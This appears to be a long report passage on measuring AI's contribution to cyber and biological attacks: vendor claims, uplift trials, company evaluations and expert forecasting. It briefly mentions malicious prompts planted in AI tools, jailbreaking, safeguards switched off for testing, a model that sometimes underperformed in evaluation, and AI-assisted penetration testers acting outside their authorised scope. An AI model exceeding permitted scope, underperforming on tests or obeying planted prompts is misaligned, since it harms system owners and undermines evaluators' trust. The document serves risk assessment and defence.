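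When a claim turns out to be worthless as evidence, an analyst should return to their earlier estimate. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that AI played a part in most ransomware attacks, and raised this to 40% after reading the MIT paper. The paper's withdrawal is a reason to go back to 20%, but not to drop to 5%, because its bad arithmetic isn't evidence against criminals using AI.

An analyst needs separate evidence to justify an estimate below 20%, and some was available in 2025. Gooding cited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which found attackers using AI for phishing, voice cloning and finding valuable targets, but found AI-driven malware only in demonstrations. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches and no evidence that AI was orchestrating it. Both findings are good reasons to doubt that AI drove most ransomware at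 that time, but they are much weaker evidence about late 2026.

Overstating the AI threat can lead companies to spend money on the wrong problem. Beaumont argued that real ransomware incidents pointed to stolen passwords and missing login checks. A company that bought an AI defence product instead of fixing those would have left the weaknesses in place.

### Weighing a claim from an interested source

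People with something to sell can be right, and they often hold the best data. But their claims are hard to use as evidence because they might have made them even if they were false. It helps to compare how likely the claim would be if the threat were small with how likely it would be if the threat were large. Bayes' rule then applies as it does to an empty incident record.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has greatly increased the number of attacks. Suppose also that a security company would publish a headline about surging AI attacks 95% of the time if this were true and, because such headlines sell products, 80% of the time if it were not. The headline is then about 1.2 times as likely if AI has greatly increased attacks as if it has not, so it should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 34%.

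A company's claims can deserve more weight when they run against its interests. CrowdStrike had little commercial reason to play down LameHug. It might have done so only 10% of the time if the program was much better than ordinary malware, compared with 50% if it was not. On those assumptions, an analyst who was initially 30% confident that LameHug was much better would drop to about 8%.

Details that outsiders can check also matter more than the headline. FunkLocker's flaws are in the program itself, so a rival firm with a copy can look for them. Outsiders cannot check some other evidence, as in the dispute over Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, but dismissing it entirely could mean ignoring the only direct evidence. Critics can have commercial interests too. Gooding's article appeared on the website of Socket, which sells security software, but anyone could open the advisories she mentioned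 and look for the word "AI".

Repetition adds no evidence if the people repeating a claim haven't checked it. An analyst who put the chance of a large threat at 30%, and thought the MIT paper was twice as likely to appear if the threat was large, would move to 46%. Treating the newsletter, Sivesind's article and TechRadar's as three more independent findings of the same strength would push the figure to 87%, although all four sources rest on one table. Surveys can also recycle a claim, though less obviously. In a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey that Gooding described, 38% of 1,100 security leaders ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Some of those leaders had probably read the headlines, so their answers are better evidence of worry than of attacks.

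### Questions to ask of a figure

| Question | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| What did AI have to do for an attack to count? | The MIT paper counted all of a group's attacks once it had labelled the group "AI-enabled" |
| What is the total, and who is in it? | The 2,811 attacks came from ten groups; CrowdStrike's 89% came without the number of attacks |
| Was there a victim? | PromptLock was a university prototype |
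| Does the original document support the wording? | CrowdStrike's "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" became "AI-enabled attacks" in its press release |
| Would the source have published this if the threat were small? | Safe Security and CrowdStrike both sell defences |

A figure can be useful even if it has weaknesses. CrowdStrike reported that attackers had planted malicious prompts in legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The company had a product to sell. It also did not report how many organisations it had checked, so the figure can't give a rate. But it counts organisations where a specific kind of attack took place, so if the cases are genuine, an analyst can use 90 as a minimum.

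## Measuring how much AI helps an attacker

Incident counts cannot measure how much AI added to an attack, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI. Uplift studies approximate that comparison with an experiment in which everyone attempts the same task but only some people have an AI system.

### How an uplift study works

The recruits should resemble the attackers the researchers are worried about. Many studies use novices, because a common fear is that chatbots could let untrained people do what once took years of study. The researchers then assign people to groups at random, so that only chance could give one group more talent or motivation than the other.

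The control group works without the AI but usually has internet access. Someone with no chatbot could still read textbooks and watch videos, so a comparison with people who had no resources would count help available from a search engine as help from the AI. A study with no control group can show only how well people did with the AI, and they might have done just as well without it.

The task can be a set of questions, a written plan or a physical product, and the outcome can be a score or a pass/fail result. Written plans are cheaper to test, but a plan that impresses a grader may still fail in a laboratory. Careful researchers don't tell graders which group produced each piece of work. They also register their main outcome in advance, so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

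Absolute uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, and relative uplift is one rate divided by the other. If hardly anyone succeeds without AI, tripling the success rate can be a tiny absolute uplift. A rise from 30% to 50% is an absolute uplift of 20 percentage points, but a relative uplift of only about 1.7. Some papers report an odds ratio instead, which exaggerates the relative uplift unless successes are rare. In the same example, the odds rise from three successes per seven failures to one success per failure, which is an odds ratio of about 2.3.

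The word "uplift" can mislead too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

The early trials in biology were planning exercises. RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability and that the chatbots dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI published a similar comparison with 100 biologists and students in early 2024. GPT-4 raised their average scores by less than one point out of ten, too little to rule out chance.

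### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help people do the physical work. Righetti, who produced the epidemic estimates, was one of the two senior authors. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using chatbots, the team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

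The participants came to a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff taught them safety but no biology. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together these tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know whether a participant had used a chatbot.

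Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Chatbot users seemed to do better on the individual tasks. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, but this comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Chatbot users also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, the share of people who got that far was larger in the chatbot group.

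Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

Over the eight weeks, participants who used chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

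### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains on tasks that people can do at a desk. They split eight sets of biology problems between two cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on the two sets of longer problems. Each of them either had AI or didn't, and most did only one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

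Across all eight sets, AI raised the novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on one coding task it rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Uplift could grow as people learn when to trust a model, even if the models stay the same.

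The exception was a long virology problem, on which the group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and suspect that this removed the advantage of having an AI to find it. That is plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

The main weakness is that six of the eight sets rest on ten people. Hundreds of answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number from hundreds of people. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, which is know-how people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. Their participants did no laboratory work, so the laboratory trial is better evidence on that point.

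### Professionals breaking into a network

In a cybersecurity trial, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. They matched the testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent, Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The others could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

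Testers with AI found an average of 15.3 security weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without, and the tester with AI found more in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 testers got into the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with AI also found a weakness in the internal part, compared with three of the 20 without. When the researchers ran the same AI alone, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average tester in either group, but it never got into the internal part.

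The gains did not extend to every tester. The highest score in the trial went to someone working without AI, and the group without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found. Testers with AI also took 505 actions outside the part of the network they had permission to attack, compared with 8 by testers without AI. This is a serious fault in a hired tester, but criminals attack without permission anyway.

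### Why the gains differ

The table compares the success rates in the three trials.

| Trial and outcome | Without AI | With AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 times |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.2 times |
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer-based biology | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 times |
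| Yu and colleagues: getting into the internal network | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 4.3 times |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. One reason is that a chatbot produces text, which can fully answer an exam question, but a novice with perfect instructions for growing cells still has to keep them clean and notice when they look unhealthy. By contrast, an AI agent attacking a network can do much of the physical work itself, because that work is typing commands.

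The measured effect of AI also depends on which outcome a study counts. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, whereas Hong and colleagues counted a success only when someone completed three difficult tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 60% but doesn't help with a hands-on step that only 5% of people complete. A study of planning would find a gain of 40 percentage points. In a study of the whole job, the success rate would rise from 1% to 3%, so with 75 people in each group, we would expect about one success without AI and two with it. Both studies could be accurate, but the second would probably report no significant effect.

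Differences between the models explain little of the gap between the two biology studies, since both mostly used models from the first half of 2025. The cybersecurity trial used a newer model, which may account for part of its larger gain. Running for eight weeks could have raised or lowered the measured gain, because it gave people with AI longer to benefit from it but also gave people without AI time to learn by trial and error. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The best evidence that the type of task matters comes from the laboratory trial, where the same people with the same chatbots appeared to gain on growing cells but not on assembling DNA.

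### Trials run by AI companies

Companies that build AI models run their own uplift trials, usually before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes one in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Experts checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

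Every protocol had at least two critical errors. The model improved the protocols considerably, but none would have worked as written. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 errors as a notable capability. Counting errors can show progress that a pass mark would miss, but the count is hard to convert into a chance of success, because someone with two errors left might find and correct them in the lab or might never notice them.

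Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial. They asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on behalf of fictional attackers with fixed budgets. Some planned with a pre-release model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without the model one day and revised with it the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

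They counted uplift as material only if scores rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that people revised. Only the uplift for radiological attacks met that rule. The biological plans showed the least uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the cases they judged. Amazon then retrained the model and changed its filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift. Under this rule, a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would not count as giving material uplift, however large the help was.

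The November 2026 trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how little a small study without an internet-only group can establish. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a pandemic virus. Half used Beam, the company's new model, and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The trial could not support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material help, because it had no group working without a model. It is some evidence that Beam was not much more helpful than Kimi K3 in a single five-hour session.

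Companies sometimes replace trials with expert judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings the card describes, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0.

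The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had closed much of the gap between them. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model, but no team tried it without the model.

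Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It already assumes its most capable models can help people with basic training make known weapons, and it applies safeguards accordingly. A trial would still be useful to outsiders who want to know how large that help is. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

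### What a null result shows

An uplift trial that finds no significant difference does not show that AI makes none, as Altman and Bland warned about "negative" medical trials. In the laboratory trial, only nine people completed the core sequence, four with chatbots and five without. If two more people with chatbots had succeeded and two fewer without, the trial would have appeared to show that chatbots double a novice's chances.

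Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish, and the forecasters they surveyed also expected far more successes than there were. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, also notes that failures in both groups weakened the trial's statistical power.

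The number of people a trial needs rises steeply as success gets rarer. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate needs about 55 people in each group if 25% succeed without AI, about 320 if 6.6% do, and about 2,300 if 1% do. Few people are likely to succeed at a serious attack, so a trial of affordable size will usually return a null result whether or not AI helps.

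The laboratory trial put a useful limit on absolute uplift. Four successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%. Chatbots clearly did not make the work easy for novices like these, who had eight weeks and the models of mid-2025. But a large relative uplift remains possible. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI would be about 17% at the top of the confidence interval.

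Smaller trials leave more uncertainty about the true success rate. Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. With no successes in ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on each person's chance of success is about 26%, so the trial cannot rule out that a quarter of such biologists would succeed. The graders' detailed criticisms of the plans are a separate reason to doubt it.

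Researchers can learn more from a trial by tracking how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, but someone who completes more steps may still never finish. Recruiting people with some training would also raise the number of successes, though the result would apply to a different kind of attacker.

### From uplift to risk

Even a large and precise uplift figure is not an estimate of risk, partly because the volunteers in uplift studies are not attackers. They take part for pay, have no wish to cause casualties, and can go home when the study ends. A real attacker might persist for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did, or might be too disturbed or secretive to work effectively.

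However, volunteers in an uplift study need only gain about as much from AI as an attacker would, even if they don't share the attacker's motives. That gain probably varies with skill and resources. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors are likely to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills to use that information. State programmes may gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, but a modest gain by a state programme could matter more.

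Researchers can therefore report uplift separately for each kind of user. Hong and colleagues looked for differences in uplift on the cell-growing task by reasoning ability, biology experience and earlier chatbot use. They found none, but their subgroups were too small to detect any but large differences. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whom studies of novices do not cover.

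Another objection is that the tasks cover only part of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and nobody carried out the plans that Amazon's participants wrote. No ethics board would allow a trial of a complete attack, but an analyst can combine the measured uplift for one step with estimates for the others in a risk model. It would be a mistake to treat the uplift for one step as the uplift for the whole attack. AI that makes planning much easier adds little to the risk if almost every attacker fails to get the materials, and a null result in the laboratory does not rule out uplift for hackers, who need no laboratory.

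Studies also differ in whether the AI's safeguards are on. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off, and Anthropic tested versions of its models trained without refusals. The public never gets these versions, but the results are still relevant if someone steals a model, finds a way around its filters, or downloads a comparable model that has none. Even with safeguards off, tests may not reveal everything a model can do, since Anthropic found its September test version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

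Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. But participants who met a refusal and found another way may not have mentioned it. The participants were also legitimate volunteers answering test questions, which is not how an attacker would use a chatbot. To learn how well safeguards work, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to a model with safeguards and others to the same model without them.

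Models also improve before a study is published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the companies had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Repeating a trial with each new model would help, but small trials are too noisy to track progress closely. In Anthropic's protocol test, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than an earlier group using Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). This may be because the Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish instead of four, or it may be chance.

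The control group becomes less realistic as well. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Since testers without AI are now unusual, a trial could instead compare each new model with the one before. That comparison suits a company deciding on a release, because a new model that is no more helpful than one already available adds little risk. It is a poor way to estimate the threat, because small increases compound. If ten successive models each raised attackers' success rate by 10%, each increase would look small, but together they would multiply the rate by 2.6. Keeping an internet-only group in every trial would show the total increase.

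## Asking experts and forecasters

An uplift trial can measure how many novices finish a laboratory task with a chatbot's help. Analysts have to use expert elicitation to estimate numbers that no trial can measure, such as how many people will want to start an epidemic in 2028 or how often the police would catch them first.

Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, cautions against treating expert elicitation as a cheap and easy substitute for research. He thinks it should build on the best available evidence, and that it is worth doing only when that evidence is not enough to base a decision on.

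### How to ask

Respondents need to know exactly which event they are being asked about. If someone asks whether AI will cause a biological disaster soon, each expert will interpret "disaster" and "soon" slightly differently. It is better to ask for the probability that an epidemic caused by people, by accident or on purpose, kills more than 100,000 people during 2028, because by 2029 most people could agree on whether that had happened.

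Experts and forecasters should give their estimates as numbers, since people understand the same words differently. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes American intelligence analysts who prefer phrases such as "distinct possibility" to numbers. It cites a 1986 experiment in which participants assigned quite different probabilities to the same phrases.

A single number doesn't show how unsure the expert is, so a careful interviewer also asks for a range. In the IDEA protocol, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The best guess comes third because someone who starts with it tends to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used these four steps to reduce overconfidence when experts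 estimated how AI would change the numbers in a risk model.

Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* singles out a 2016 study by Chang and colleagues, which tested one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, as especially compelling evidence that such training makes forecasters more accurate.

Group discussion can make estimates worse if junior members defer to a famous professor, or if people defend a number because they have said it aloud. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid these problems. Panel members each send an estimate and their reasons to an organiser, who returns a summary of everyone's numbers and arguments without names. The members then revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds.

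Suppose five experts estimate the chance that DNA suppliers would block a dangerous order, and four answer between 70% and 90%. The fifth answers 20% and explains that some suppliers do not screen short sequences. The others may not have known that, and can lower their estimates without admitting it in front of colleagues. But if the fifth expert gives no reason and moves to 75% in the next round to match the rest, the panel will look more certain even though the others have not learned about the gap in screening. Organisers therefore need to ask people why they changed their answers.

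A Delphi panel normally gives everyone's answer the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts by performance. Each expert answers questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values: one they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

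If experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle bands and one above the highest value. Cooke's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. An expert whose true answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 into the four bands scores about 0.83. One whose answers fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 has 12 of the 20 outside their ranges and scores about one in 700,000. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, because very wide ranges usually contain the true answer but aren't very useful. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

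Analysts have used Cooke's method on ageing gas pipes, arsenic in the air and the doses at which biological weapons would infect people. It is harder to use on AI-enabled attacks. An analyst could test experts by asking how many people the police arrested for possessing ricin last year, or what share of DNA orders a supplier rejected, but an expert who does well on those questions may still be a poor judge of how many people will try to start an epidemic in 2028.

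### A survey on AI and epidemics

The largest elicitation on AI and biological risk ran from December 2024 to February 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists who have forecast accurately in past tournaments. Among the experts, 78% had doctorates and 27 had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

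The Institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and several sets of safeguards. The median expert's answers to some of these were:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
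| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers on how the capabilities would change the risk.

Under the safeguards in the last row, governments would require the most capable models to stay proprietary and to have protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought that together these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Companies still release capable models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, so the 0.4% estimate is for a world with stricter rules than today's.

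The two middle rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all untrained people could make influenza virus, that would surely be more alarming than a machine that answers laboratory questions well, yet the median risk is slightly lower for the first (1.25%) than for the second (1.5%). The medians have wide margins of error, so this difference may be noise and does not support a strong conclusion.

The 0.3% may also include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The Institute defined "human-caused" to include accidents in a later survey, and respondents to this one may have understood the term the same way. Righetti's estimates of 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it are not directly comparable, because they cover only lone attackers.

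Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. For the troubleshooting test, the median forecast was after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The Institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

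The experts' conditional forecast of 1.5% did not automatically become their estimate that April. Someone who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 might have taken an early pass to mean that AI was improving far faster than they had thought in every field. Part of the jump to 1.5% could reflect that wider inference, which the test result alone would not justify.

When the Institute surveyed a different panel in the second half of 2025, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had passed the test months earlier. Perhaps the new panel had not heard about the result, or thought a written test was weak evidence about laboratory work. The first panel's conditional forecast poorly predicted what similar people believed once the condition was met.

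### Predicting the laboratory trial

The second panel had a question with a known answer. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of novices would complete its three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

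| Group | Internet only | Internet and chatbots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. The virologists may have forgotten how hard these techniques are to learn, though that is a guess. With so few people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant, but the ranking held in more than three quarters of the simulations in which the researchers redrew their sample.

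The superforecasters' lead shrinks if the forecasts are judged on uplift. Virologists expected chatbots to raise novices' success rate by about 10 percentage points and superforecasters expected about 8, but no such gain appeared. The virologists were closer in relative terms, since they expected the success rate to rise by a third and the superforecasters expected it to double. The superforecasters were mostly better at judging how novices would do without a chatbot, which is useful for estimating baseline risk but of little use for estimating the effect of AI.

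In one of the two surveys, experts expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the virologists' written answers. In the other, they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the lab. Analysts therefore cannot correct a panel's forecasts by assuming that experts always overestimate or always underestimate AI.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people did not change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. That seems a small response, given that the success rate with chatbots was about a fifth of what they had predicted, but it is defensible because the trial tested only one of the barriers to an attack.

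The forecasters also estimated the risk under other possible results. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with chatbots, it would rise to 1.3%. They expected lower success rates in the next few years, with a median forecast for the chatbot group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

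Even the 15 people whom Parry and colleagues identified as the most accurate trial forecasters disagreed widely on the larger question. Their median risk estimate in the first round was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. For the full panel, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

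Before the second round, the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The range of forecasts was much narrower in that round, which the researchers took as a sign of growing consensus. Nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the middle.

### The Lugar survey

The forecasts in an older survey can now be checked against events. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported their median estimates for the next five years: a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, 10% for a major biological attack, 15% for a chemical one and 25% for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive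 material across much of a city.

The best-known figure is Lugar's own estimate from the replies, not an answer to any of the questions. He wrote that they suggested a combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten. He did not explain how he reached these numbers, and Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) could not reproduce either in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Lugar or his staff may have combined the medians as if the four risks were independent, which gives 48% over five years and 67% over ten. He pointed out that the risks are not independent. If they rise and fall together, for instance because one determined group might try several weapons, the true combined figure would be lower, which may be why he wrote "as high as".

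Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks has happened, though that depends somewhat on the wording of the question. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007. Most of the deaths came from the explosions, but Lugar's question mentioned only "numerous fatalities", without giving a number or saying what had to cause them. In December 2009, with the five years nearly over, one of the 85 respondents referred wryly to "our pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

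The years without an attack are weaker evidence against Lugar's forecast than one might think. If the five-year risk really was 50%, there was also a 50% chance of five years without an attack. Suppose a sceptic in 2005 had put the risk at 5% every five years. The chance of ten years without an attack would then be 90% on the sceptic's estimate and 30% on Lugar's, so the decade favoured the sceptic by three to one. If both five-year rates had continued for 20 years, the record would favour the sceptic by about 13 to one. Four people were plainly wrong, because they had put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%.

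Lugar's defenders could add that he was campaigning for more spending on securing weapons, and that his warning may have turned out false because people acted on it. The survey cannot show whether this happened, because Lugar did not ask what the risk would be with and without the extra spending. The epidemic survey was better designed in this respect, because respondents estimated the risk both with and without safeguards.

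The way people used the percentage scale probably inflated the averages too. Booker and colleagues found that 12.3% of the answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Many respondents probably wrote 50%, and some may have meant that they had no idea. Such answers raise an average a lot when the true risk is small. If 72 people say 5% and 10 people who don't know say 50%, the average is 10.5%, while the median is still 5%.

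Changing the format of the question can reduce the problem. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a point on a line than when they wrote down a number, especially if they were not good with numbers. Lugar could also have asked for ranges, which would have shown which answers of 50% were real forecasts.

Lugar warned that he did not intend his survey as a scientific poll, but few of the people who quoted it repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

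### Why very small probabilities are hard to judge

Forecasters learn from being scored, but scoring works poorly for rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. They score 0.000009 and 0.000225 if there is no epidemic, and 0.994 and 0.970 if there is one, so either both look excellent or both look terrible. Neither outcome is much evidence of who was right, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of five.

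A long track record does not reliably show whether a forecaster overstates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagined two forecasters who always know the exact probability of an event, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, they would need about 100 million.

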